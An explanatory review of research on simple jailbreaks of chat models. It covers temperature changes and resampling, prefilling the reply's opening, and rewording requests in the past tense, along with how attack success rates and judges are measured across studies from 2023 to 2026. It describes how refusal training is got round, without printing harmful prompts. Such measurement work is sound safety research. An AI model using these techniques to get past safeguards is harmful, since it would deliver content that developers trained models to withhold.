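# Simple Jailbreaks of Safety-Trained Chat Models: Methods, Costs and Evidence

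## What a simple jailbreak is and how success is counted

A jailbreak is a way of getting a chat model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Chat models are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that developers have tuned to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Developers also train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A *simple jailbreak* works without a gradient (a calculation on the model's internals, explained below) or a search that uses feedback to improve the prompt. The attacker might change a sampling setting, reword the request, or type it with random errors.

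The oldest results in this field concern models from 2023 and 2024, but the weakness remains. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried eleven published jailbreaks on eight models for MLCommons, a consortium that writes AI benchmarks. The average share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% with the jailbreaks. It rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models but fell for three of the larger ones.

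### How a reply comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step. If the three tokens of a reply have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the reply has probability 0.36. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the formal version.

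Each token in the model's reply depends on all the tokens before it, including those earlier in the reply. The user's message and the reply form a single sequence. The chat software inserts markers between them and often puts the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) at the front.

*Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable next token, so the same input gives the same reply every time. Otherwise the software draws the token at random, and *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T, it in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. As the temperature approaches zero, the most probable token's chance approaches 100%,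 as in greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. The top-k and top-p settings drop improbable tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

*Refusal training* is the fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes two usual stages. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good replies, and preference optimisation then adjusts it towards the kinds of reply people prefer.

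As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for lemon cake recipes. When a user asks for one, the model puts most of the probability on tokens that begin an apology, but some may remain on tokens that begin a recipe. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent unchanged harmful requests 100 times each to Llama 2, a model from 2023, and interpreted the results as a sign of "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

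Greedy decoding can hide a remaining chance that the model will comply. Suppose, as a simplification, that the first token decides whether the model refuses, with a 60% probability of the apology and a 40% probability of the recipe. The model then refuses every time under greedy decoding, but gives the recipe in about 40% of tries when sampled at temperature 1. Many experiments nevertheless use greedy decoding. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) used it to make testing more efficient. Sampling is common in ordinary use. For example, Ollama, the program Nguyen and colleagues used to run Llama 2, has a default temperature of 0.8.

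### The scale of effort

Methods of getting round refusal training vary widely in how much they require of the attacker. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum of complexity, with optimisation-based attacks at the high end. These attacks improve a prompt step by step using gradients, token probabilities or the model's replies. Two of them are the usual points of comparison.

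Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method of Zou and colleagues, searches for a string of tokens that, when added to the end of a request, makes the model as likely as possible to begin its reply by agreeing. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to estimate how changing one token would affect that likelihood. It then tests a batch of promising replacements and keeps the best one.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which uses a second language model to write a prompt for the target model. If a judge scores the reply as a failed jailbreak, the second model receives the prompt, reply and score and writes a new prompt. PAIR is limited to 90 queries per request, compared with roughly 256,000 for GCG.

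Simple jailbreaks stand at the cheap end. There are six main kinds:

- changing the sampling settings
- *prefilling*, also called priming: supplying the first words of the reply, which the model then continues
- rewording the request
- putting a few examples in front of it
- *random augmentation*: changing the prompt at random, for instance by deleting characters
- *plain resampling*: sending the same prompt again and drawing a new reply

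Any of these methods is still simple if an attacker repeats it many times and keeps whichever reply is useful, as long as no reply influences the next prompt. In the experiments of Vega and colleagues, the attacker makes 25 independent random changes to a request and succeeds if the model complies with at least one of the resulting prompts. PAIR may send no more prompts than that, but it isn't simple because each new prompt is based on the failure of the last.

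The term "low-resource" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. When Vega and colleagues write of "low-resource and unsophisticated attackers", they mean people without powerful hardware or much skill. A "low-resource language" is one with little text to train on. The low-resource language attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested translates requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani. This attack also takes few resources to run, but its name refers to the languages.

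### Four levels of access

An attacker needs access as well as effort, because even a method that takes almost no effort is useless to someone whose chat window does not allow it.

The lowest level of access is *black-box access*, which means sending prompts and reading replies. Under the definition Maple and colleagues use for the MLCommons benchmark, the attacker controls only the input prompt and cannot see the weights (the numbers that make up the model), the system prompt or any internal mechanism. Rewording, adding examples, random augmentation and PAIR need only this access. Plain resampling also works if the service samples its replies, but under greedy decoding, asking again returns the same refusal.

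Some programming interfaces also let an attacker set the sampling temperature along with the prompt. Raising it can make replies more varied. Zou and colleagues set it to zero for the ChatGPT and Claude models they tested in 2023 because they wanted repeatable results.

To prefill the reply, meaning to supply its first words, the attacker has to place text after the marker that opens the model's turn, where a user's words do not normally go. Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* that anyone who runs a model on their own machine can do this. A company that runs the model on its own servers can prevent it by putting the user's text only where the user's message belongs. Vega and colleagues judged that OpenAI's chat services very likely worked this way in 2023 and left GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 out of their study.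 Benchmarks differ on whether they allow prefilling. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) does not let an attacker prefill the reply or alter the system prompt.

The highest level of access is having the weights. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Whoever does so has all the other levels of access and can also compute gradients, which GCG requires. Maple and colleagues note that nobody can centrally patch an open-weight model once someone finds a weakness.

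A single attack can involve more than one level of access. GCG needs a model's weights to find a suffix, so Zou and colleagues ran it on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco. They then sent the finished suffixes to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as ordinary prompts, which requires only black-box access. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

### Requests and judges

To measure a jailbreak, researchers need harmful requests to try it on. Four public sets recur throughout the literature:

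- AdvBench, from Zou and colleagues in 2023, has 500 harmful instructions by their count, plus 500 harmful strings for the model to reproduce exactly.
- HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues in 2024, has 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 are text and 110 include an image.
- JailbreakBench, from 2024, has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic, to catch models that refuse too much.
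- SORRY-Bench, from Xie and colleagues in 2024, has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories, along with 20 reworded or encoded versions of every request.

Benchmark sizes vary slightly between papers. The priming study used 520 AdvBench instructions, and the random-augmentation study used an earlier version of SORRY-Bench with 450 requests in 45 categories. AdvBench contains near-duplicates, so Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 instructions from which earlier researchers had removed them. The choice of benchmark affects the result. GCG did worse on JailbreakBench than in earlier reports, and Chao and colleagues attributed this mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

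A *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether a reply counts as a success. The simplest judges search for stock refusal phrases and count the reply as a success if they find none. Others are classifiers trained for the purpose, or general language models given written instructions.

Xie and colleagues count a reply as fulfilling the request if it provides substantial content that directly helps, even if it opens with an apology or adds a warning. A reply that agrees but offers nothing useful counts as a refusal. In the lemon-cake example, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" followed by a full recipe is a success for the attacker, but a phrase-matching judge would count it as a refusal. Different judges can produce very different success rates for the same attack. The translation attack of Nguyen and colleagues scored 96.0% with phrase matching and 2.7% with a language model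 as judge.

### One try or many

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests for which an attack is judged to have succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate is a fraction of the attacker's goals, not of the attacks. Suppose an attacker sends each of 100 requests 25 times, and 30 of the 2,500 attempts succeed, each for a different request. The attack success rate is 30%, although only 1.2% of the attempts succeeded.

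That 30% is an *any-success rate*, meaning that a request counts as a success if at least one of its K replies succeeds. Here K is 25. The *one-try rate* is the share of requests that succeed when each gets a single reply. Published papers use "attack success rate" for both, often without specifying which.

A short calculation connects them for a single request. Let p be the probability that one try succeeds, and suppose that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

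1 − (1 − p)^K.

Suppose the lemon-cake model outputs its recipe once in a hundred tries, so p = 0.01. The attacker's chance of getting the recipe is 22% after 25 tries, about 60% after 90 (PAIR's limit) and 98% after 392. The chance rises only because the attacker tries more often, as the model gets no weaker and the prompt no better. Even if p were 0.001, the chance after 392 tries would be about 32%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because Yangsibo Huang and colleagues drew that many replies per request in a 2023 experiment on sampling settings.

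The formula assumes that tries are independent and have the same chance of success. Plain resampling at fixed settings meets these conditions, and so does random augmentation if the attacker draws each change afresh in the same way. PAIR does not, because each of its prompts depends on earlier replies. Under greedy decoding, an unchanged prompt gives K identical replies, so the any-success rate equals the one-try rate however large K is. Random changes to the prompt can still make the replies vary. Because p differs between requests, applying the formula to the average one-try rate of a whole request set gives the wrong any-success rate for the set.

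Some researchers modify the any-success rule. In the random-augmentation study, Vega and colleagues worried that judging 25 replies gives 25 chances to flag a harmless one by mistake. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if the share of replies judged successful exceeded a threshold. They used human labels to set a separate threshold for each kind of random change.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, extend the rule from repeated replies to different versions of an attack. They define "union coverage" as the share of requests on which at least one tested version succeeds. They ran PAIR on the open-weight model Mistral-7B with three instruction templates for the attacking model. The best template alone succeeded on 69% of requests, while at least one of the three succeeded on 88%.

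The terminology is not settled. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" means an any-success rate in one paper and the success rate of the single best template in another.

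## Experiments that change how the reply is generated

An attacker can leave a harmful request unchanged and change only how the model generates its reply. Researchers have done this by varying the sampling settings and by writing the first words of the reply themselves, which is called prefilling. Both lines of work began in 2023, with surprisingly high success rates for so little effort. Later experiments support a much weaker claim about sampling settings, but prefilling still works on much newer models.

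### The 2023 study of sampling settings

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tried 49 configurations of temperature, top-k and top-p and drew eight replies under each, for a total of 392 replies per request. They used a scoring model to pick the reply that looked most harmful, and a separate classifier, trained the same way on different data, to determine whether that reply counted as a success. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an attack success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, the gradient-based search. They concluded that changing the settings was the more effective attack.

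Chouldechova and colleagues later criticized this comparison because it gave the two methods different numbers of tries. For GCG, Huang's team ran 500 steps of the search on each request, added the final suffix, and drew a single reply, so the 31% is a one-try rate. The 89% is in effect an any-success rate with K = 392. Strictly, a request succeeded only if the scoring model picked a reply that the classifier accepted, but the re-analysis found that this requirement lowers the rate only modestly. Even a 1% chance of success per reply becomes near certainty over 392 replies, so almost any method judged this way will look strong compared with one given a single reply.

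They suggest a fairer test using the 500 suffixes that GCG produces during its search for each request. One could send 392 of these and count the request as a success if any of them worked. Without such a test, the two published figures don't show which method is better.

### The replication

The 2023 design also left unclear whether the high rate came from settings that made the model more likely to comply or simply from asking 392 times. To separate these causes, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters). They kept the original 100 requests, the 49 configurations and the released classifier, but drew 49 replies under each configuration instead of eight, so they could calculate both a one-try rate and an any-success rate for each configuration separately. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, because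 the original range had stopped at 1.0.

On the 13B model, the one-try rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the any-success rate over 49 replies rose with temperature, top-k and top-p. A second set of 160 requests from another benchmark showed the same pattern. If looser settings had made the model more likely to comply on a typical try, the one-try rate should have risen too. For single replies, the replication partly contradicts the 2023 paper's claim that models are more vulnerable under certain settings.

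The ranking might reverse, with GCG ahead, if each method got only one reply. One reply to an unchanged request succeeded about 20% of the time in the replication, while one reply to a request with a GCG suffix succeeded 31% of the time in the 2023 study. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments.

The one-try rate rose more clearly with temperature on the 7B version than on the 13B version. So changing the settings can have an effect by itself, and the size of that effect depends on the model.

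The replication also reused the 2023 classifier, which may overcount successes. Nguyen and colleagues used the same classifier when they sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, at temperature 0.8. It counted 80% of the requests as successes. A general language model, given stricter instructions to rate how specific and convincing each answer was, counted 50%. One of the researchers read the replies and counted about 42%, though they describe this reading as informal and subjective. Some of the replies were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The 2023 figure of 89% may well be too high for the same reason.

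Even the lowest of these figures is far above the zero measured by all three automatic judges when the model got one try at each of the same 50 requests. Sampling repeatedly at an ordinary temperature was enough to produce the difference, without any tuning.

### Why one rate stays flat while the other climbs

The explanation is that a higher temperature makes the model more likely to answer requests that it almost always refuses. Suppose again that the first token decides whether the model trained to refuse lemon cake recipes apologizes or gives the recipe. At temperature 1, the apology has a probability of 99% and the recipe 1%. At temperature 2, the software in effect takes the square root of each probability and rescales them to sum to 100%, which raises the recipe's probability to about 9%.

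Suppose the same model is badly trained on orange cake and gives that recipe 80% of the time. At temperature 2, this falls to about 67%. A higher temperature moves the probability of getting either recipe closer to 50%, which makes the orange cake recipe harder for the attacker to get and the other recipe easier.

Across a whole set of requests, the two movements can cancel out. Suppose there are 100 forbidden recipes. At a low temperature, the model always gives 20 of them and never gives the other 80. The one-try rate is 20%, and the any-success rate is also 20%, however often the attacker asks. At a higher temperature, suppose that the chance for the first 20 recipes falls to 80%, while the chance for the other 80 rises from zero to 5%:

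- The one-try rate is still 20%, since 20 × 0.80 + 80 × 0.05 = 20 recipes out of 100.
- The any-success rate over 49 replies is about 94%, because a 5% chance per reply becomes a 92% chance over 49 replies.

The chance of at least one success in K attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^K, rises steeply when p is close to zero and then flattens out. With 49 attempts, raising p from 0% to 5% therefore helps the attacker a great deal, while lowering it from 100% to 80% makes almost no difference because at least one success is still almost certain.

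The numbers above are invented, but Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of shift when they estimated each request's chance of success separately. As the temperature rose, the chance fell for many requests, while more requests moved from practically zero to slightly higher. They conclude that the high success rates come from combining varied output with many tries, and that the configuration itself does not improve the attack.

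The attack can still cause harm, because someone who can ask 49 times and recognise a useful answer gets more from the model at a higher temperature. But the replication undermines the idea that changing the settings stops the model from refusing.

### Sampling settings on newer models

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open-weight models newer than Llama 2, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen sent each model 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

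The labels became less stable as the temperature rose. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests that received different labels across the five tries rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. On Gemma 3 12B, it rose from 4.9% to 12.6%. Yet the average rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen warns against reading this as better safety, because replies at higher temperatures may be less coherent. As in the replication, individual outcomes varied more but the average did not rise.

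In Larsen's results, consistency also varied by topic. Of 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Larsen assigned the topics by keyword, so the categories are rough. Refusals seem least consistent when it is unclear whether the request is harmful, and a success rate that mixes such requests with plainly dangerous ones will overstate what an attacker gains by asking again.

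Between 5% and 12% of requests changed label at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding should in theory give the same reply every time. Some of these changes were noise from the judge, and some probably came from tiny numerical differences between runs on graphics processors. Chouldechova and colleagues also occasionally got slightly different text from a setting that should have been equivalent to greedy decoding.

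*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports that attack success rose consistently between temperatures 0 and 1 on most of the models it covers, with large differences between models. That study tested jailbreaks, whereas Larsen sent requests with no jailbreak, so the increase doesn't directly contradict Larsen's flat average. But given this increase and the rise on Llama 2 7B, a general claim that temperature doesn't affect the one-try rate seems too strong.

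The most recent measurements come from Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They gave 2,650 prompts to seven open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three versions of Gemma 4. For each model, they found the prompts that it refused under greedy decoding. They then drew ten replies to each of those prompts at temperatures 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 and checked whether the model still refused. A panel of three classifier models labelled the replies by majority vote.

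At temperature 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the sampled replies were still refusals. But an attacker needs only one successful reply, so the following table gives the share of refused prompts for which at least one of the ten replies was a coherent non-refusal.

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
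| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |

These are any-success rates with K = 10, and they are lower than the average would suggest. If every refused prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal on each try, about 57% would lose it at least once in ten tries, but the highest rate for any model was 38%. Part of the gap arises because unreadable replies count as lost refusals but not as coherent non-refusals. The rest is probably because the same prompts lose their refusals repeatedly while many others stay refused.

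A non-refusal is also a weaker result than a successful jailbreak. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, and Howard and colleagues counted replies as non-refusals whether or not they gave useful help. However, their panel seems to have overcounted refusals. It agreed with human readers on 45 of 50 replies, and it labelled the other five as refusals when most of the readers did not.

Raising the temperature too far makes the text unreadable. With its default sampling settings, Llama 3.1 produced degenerate text in 70.5% of replies at temperature 1.5 and in 99.97% at 2.0. Howard and colleagues had to use a different rule for dropping improbable tokens to get readable output from it. The other six models produced readable text with their default or recommended settings. As these token-filtering rules improve, developers and users have more reason to run models at high temperatures for variety,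 which also weakens refusals.

### How prefilling works

Sampling settings only shift the odds of how a reply begins, whereas an attacker who prefills the reply chooses the beginning outright.

Write x for the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the reply. In normal use, the probability of the next token is:

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In a prefilling attack, the attacker fixes the first k tokens, written ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and the software begins drawing at position k + 1:

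yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) give this form in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. The model and the request are unchanged, but the model continues a reply that it would almost never have started itself.

The lemon cake example shows how much difference prefilling can make. The probability that the model agrees and then gives the recipe is the probability that it agrees, multiplied by the probability that it gives the recipe once it has agreed. Suppose the model agrees once in a thousand tries, but gives the recipe 90% of the time after agreeing. Without prefilling, the attacker's chance of getting the recipe is 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.09%. Prefilling the agreement raises the first factor to 1 and the chance to 90%. A higher temperature can raise the first factor only slightly.

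The attack depends on the second factor being large, which it will be if refusal training has mostly affected the first few tokens of the reply. Researchers call this shallow alignment. A model that had also learned to stop and refuse in the middle of an answer would be harder to attack this way. Only experiments can show whether a given model has learned to do this.

### The 2023 priming experiment

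Vega and colleagues tested this in 2023 on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Each request needed a suitable opening, and writing hundreds by hand would have required a proper study with human participants. Instead, they showed 15 examples to a language model without safety training and asked it to write openings that signalled agreement without containing the harmful content itself. They used 35 of the 520 AdvBench requests to develop this procedure and the other 485 for the test.

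The researchers compared three conditions: the request alone, the request with a reply opening that only agreed, and the request with a slightly longer opening that also began to answer. Llama Guard, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, judged the replies. One researcher also read the replies from Llama 2 7B.

| Model and judge | Plain request | Opening that agrees | Longer opening |
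|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Llama Guard | 0% | about 20% | 66.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, human reader | 0.4% | 35.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, Llama Guard | 0% | 22.9% | 51.1% |
| Vicuna 7B, Llama Guard | 6.4% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Vicuna 13B, Llama Guard | 1.2% | 85.0% | 85.8% |

The experiment avoids the flaw in the GCG comparison because each condition used one opening per request and did not select from hundreds of replies. Llama 2 went from refusing nearly all requests to complying with most of them. Vicuna was so weakly protected that an opening that simply agreed was enough to make it comply, and the extra words added almost nothing.

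The figures of 66% and 91% for the same replies differ because Llama Guard and the human reader often disagreed. In 30.9% of all the replies, the human reader found harmful content where Llama Guard found none, and in 6.2% the reverse happened. Vega and colleagues think that the classifier put too much weight on apologies and missed harmful content next to them. The human reader's rule also favoured the attacker, since a reply counted as harmful if it gave some real harmful content, even if the model then broke off and refused. This rule makes sense if the attacker only wants the content, but the human reader's figure rests on one person's judgement, and that person was also an author of the study.

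Neither judge measured the quality of the answers. Vega and colleagues noticed that a reply could comply and still be very general or wrong, and they thought high-quality harmful answers were much harder to get than compliant ones. The 91% is therefore a compliance rate, not the share of requests that gave the attacker something useful.

### Prefilling on current open-weight models

For two years, most follow-up work covered a few models and a few kinds of opening. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at the research non-profit FAR.AI published a much larger study, which tested 23 prefilling strategies on 50 open-weight models from six providers. Their main set of requests, ClearHarm, has 179 unambiguously harmful items, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This avoids the borderline cases that cause much of the instability in Larsen's data.

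Each of the 23 strategies came in five versions, so the attacker had 5 × 23 = 115 openings for each request. A strategy counted as successful on a request if any of its five versions succeeded. Each strategy's success rate is therefore an any-success rate with K = 5. If the attacker may use every strategy, K is 115.

With so many tries, the comparison could have had the same flaw as the one with GCG. Struppek and colleagues prevented this by also sending each plain request 115 times. They divided the replies into 23 groups of five and reported the best group, just as they reported the best strategy. This gave the plain requests as many tries as the attack and the same advantage from picking the best result afterwards.

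The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7, over 90% to Kimi-K2-Thinking, and 96% to DeepSeek-R1. The next table compares some of the results with the matched baseline. "Instruct" and "Thinking" are two versions of the same model, and the "Thinking" version writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Best group of 5 plain queries | Best prefilling strategy | All 115 plain queries | All 115 prefills |
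|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, prefill in the reasoning | 0.6% | 17.3% | 0.6% | 25.1% |

Qwen3-Next Instruct answered 7% of the requests when asked each one 115 times without a prefill, and 87% when a single prefill strategy was tried in five versions. Repetition can't explain that difference. It does explain much of the success on DeepSeek-R1, which answered 83% of requests when asked 115 times without a prefill.

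In the two rows for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the success rate varies greatly with where the supplied text goes. Text placed in the model's reasoning mostly failed, and the rate above 90% comes from runs in which the model did no reasoning first. Openings tailored to a specific model worked better than general ones against some of the more resistant models.

Success rates also vary with the opening used. Averaged over six large models, the most successful strategy reached 73.7%, while some others stayed below 20%. The older approach of agreeing to the specific request averaged 47.1%. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar average, 49.6%, for five models given the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeing reply without the paper's defence. The figures above 90% belong to the best of 23 strategies, so a figure near 50% is probably a better guide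 to what a simple, unselected prefill achieves.

Larger models were no safer in general. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, the any-success rate over all prefills rose from 70% for the 4B model to 84% for the 235B model. In 2023, by contrast, the 13B version of Llama 2 resisted somewhat better than the 7B version. Struppek and colleagues suspect that training matters more than size.

### How much the 2026 figures can bear

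Two classifier models judged the replies, and a reply counted only if both classified it as harmful and the one that graded helpfulness scored it at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This rule greatly lowered some of the rates. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best strategy scored 88% with one judge and 97% with the other, but 32% when both had to agree. For Qwen3-Next Instruct, the baseline rate on 115 plain queries was 7%, but it would have been 70% with one of the judges alone, which would have hidden most of the effect of prefilling. The rates in the table are therefore conservative, and a reader who compares them with rates from a single-judge study will underestimate how vulnerable the newer models are.

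Most of the reasoning models produced the harmful content in their reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes. That seems right for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model can read everything it writes. It would be less clear for a service that shows users only the final answer.

As in 2023, nobody checked whether the answers were correct. Struppek and colleagues expect that most were, since the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions, but the requests asked for fairly general information and needed little reasoning. They also measured how prefilling affects performance on harmless mathematics problems. Most strategies made little or no difference to Qwen3-Next's scores, but GPT-OSS's scores fell by 10 to 54 percentage points from a baseline of 96.2% when its reasoning was skipped. An attacker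 who has to skip a model's reasoning to get past its refusal may end up with a much weaker model, although this will matter less for requests that only need facts.

Someone who has the weights can also edit them to remove the refusals, and people already publish such "abliterated" versions of open-weight models. With five plain queries per request and no prefill, these versions answered 78% of the requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 92% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98% for GPT-OSS 120B. When another model compared the answers in pairs, it chose the prefilled ones in 87% of cases for GPT-OSS, but the abliterated ones in 86% and 92% for the two Qwen models. On open-weight models, then, prefilling is mostly an easier way to get answers that an attacker could get anyway.

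Users can't edit the weights of models that companies run on their own servers. However, some providers' APIs let customers supply the start of a reply, as Struppek and colleagues note. Those customers can use a method that would otherwise require running the model themselves, although the provider can still filter inputs and outputs.

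## Experiments that reword the request or add examples

Unlike prefilling, which requires the attacker to write into the model's reply, rewording a request or putting examples of compliance before it needs only an ordinary prompt, so black-box access is enough. Studies from 2023 and 2024 reported success rates above 80% for both rewording and adding examples on OpenAI's leading models of the time. Later tests found much lower rates on many newer models, but not all.

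### The past-tense study

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested whether a model that refuses a request also refuses a question about how people did the same thing in the past. In the lemon-cake example, the user would replace the request for a recipe with a question about how people used to bake lemon cakes.

A helper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rewrote each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench in the past tense up to 20 times. Both the helper and the target model ran at temperature 1, so the wordings and the replies varied. A request counted as a success if at least one reply was unsafe. No reply influenced the next rewording, so the method is a simple jailbreak even with 20 tries.

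GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, as judged by GPT-4. Rewording each request once in the past tense raised this to 57%, and trying 20 rewordings raised it to 88%. The rise from 1% to 57% is more informative because it doesn't depend on repeated tries.

Repetition alone probably can't explain the 88% either. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent the unchanged JailbreakBench requests to GPT-4o up to 36 times each, also at temperature 1, and got at least one harmful reply for only 8% of them. They used a different model as the judge, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

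The rise from 57% to 88% is slower than independent tries would produce. If every request had a 57% chance of success on each try, the share of requests that succeeded at least once would reach about 97% after four tries. In the experiment, this share often began to level off after ten tries. Some requests evidently succeed in almost any past-tense wording, while others almost never do.

The next table gives results for seven of the eight models in the main experiment. The direct-request column uses the GPT-4 judge, and the past-tense and future-tense columns show any-success rates with K = 20.

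| Model | Direct request | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama 3 70B judge | Past tense, rule-based judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 80% | 42% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 70% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 73% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 68% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 61% | 5% |
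| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 32% | 11% |

Llama 3 ran with a system prompt designed to strengthen refusals, while the other models had their default prompts, so its low figures aren't evidence that its training was better. The eighth model, R2D2, had extra training against GCG, the gradient-based attack. The attack success rate against it still rose from 23% with direct requests to 98% with past-tense ones, so training against one kind of attack gave it little protection against a much simpler one.

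The three judges' success rates for GPT-4o differ by up to 23 percentage points. The rule-based judge also counted 13% of GPT-4o's replies to direct requests as successes, compared with 1% for the other two, so rewording doesn't account for all of its 73%. But the success rate rose by at least 60 points under all three judges, so rewording did have an effect on GPT-4o, though its size is uncertain.

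### Which rewordings and requests failed

Putting the requests into the future tense also worked, but less well. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, it succeeded on 5% of requests, compared with 53% for the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two reasons. Training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The results are consistent with both explanations.

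Success also varied by topic. For most models, rewording requests in the past tense worked on nearly all requests about hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions. It worked less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because these requests contain words that signal harm in any tense.

The method also tended to fail on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event. This is to be expected, because an account of how people baked lemon cakes may well contain a recipe, but an account of how people wrote poems doesn't contain the poem the attacker wanted.

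Disagreement between judges also limits the results for o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning models. With 20 tries, rewording in the past tense succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview when GPT-4 judged the answers, but on 50% for both when Llama 3 did. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that many of the supposed successes were vague, such as general advice on writing a certain kind of article instead of the article itself. They conclude that the reasoning models didn't refuse much more often but gave less informative answers.

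OpenAI had also put an input filter in front of the o1 models, which blocked an average of 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The rewording made the filter less effective too, although the researchers had not set out to defeat it.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks from the papers and any available code. Their version of the past-tense attack reached 83.9% on GPT-4o, close to the original 88%. This supports the original figure, but the replication was not fully independent of it, because their system made a second attempt when its first result fell more than ten points short of the published one, as happened here.

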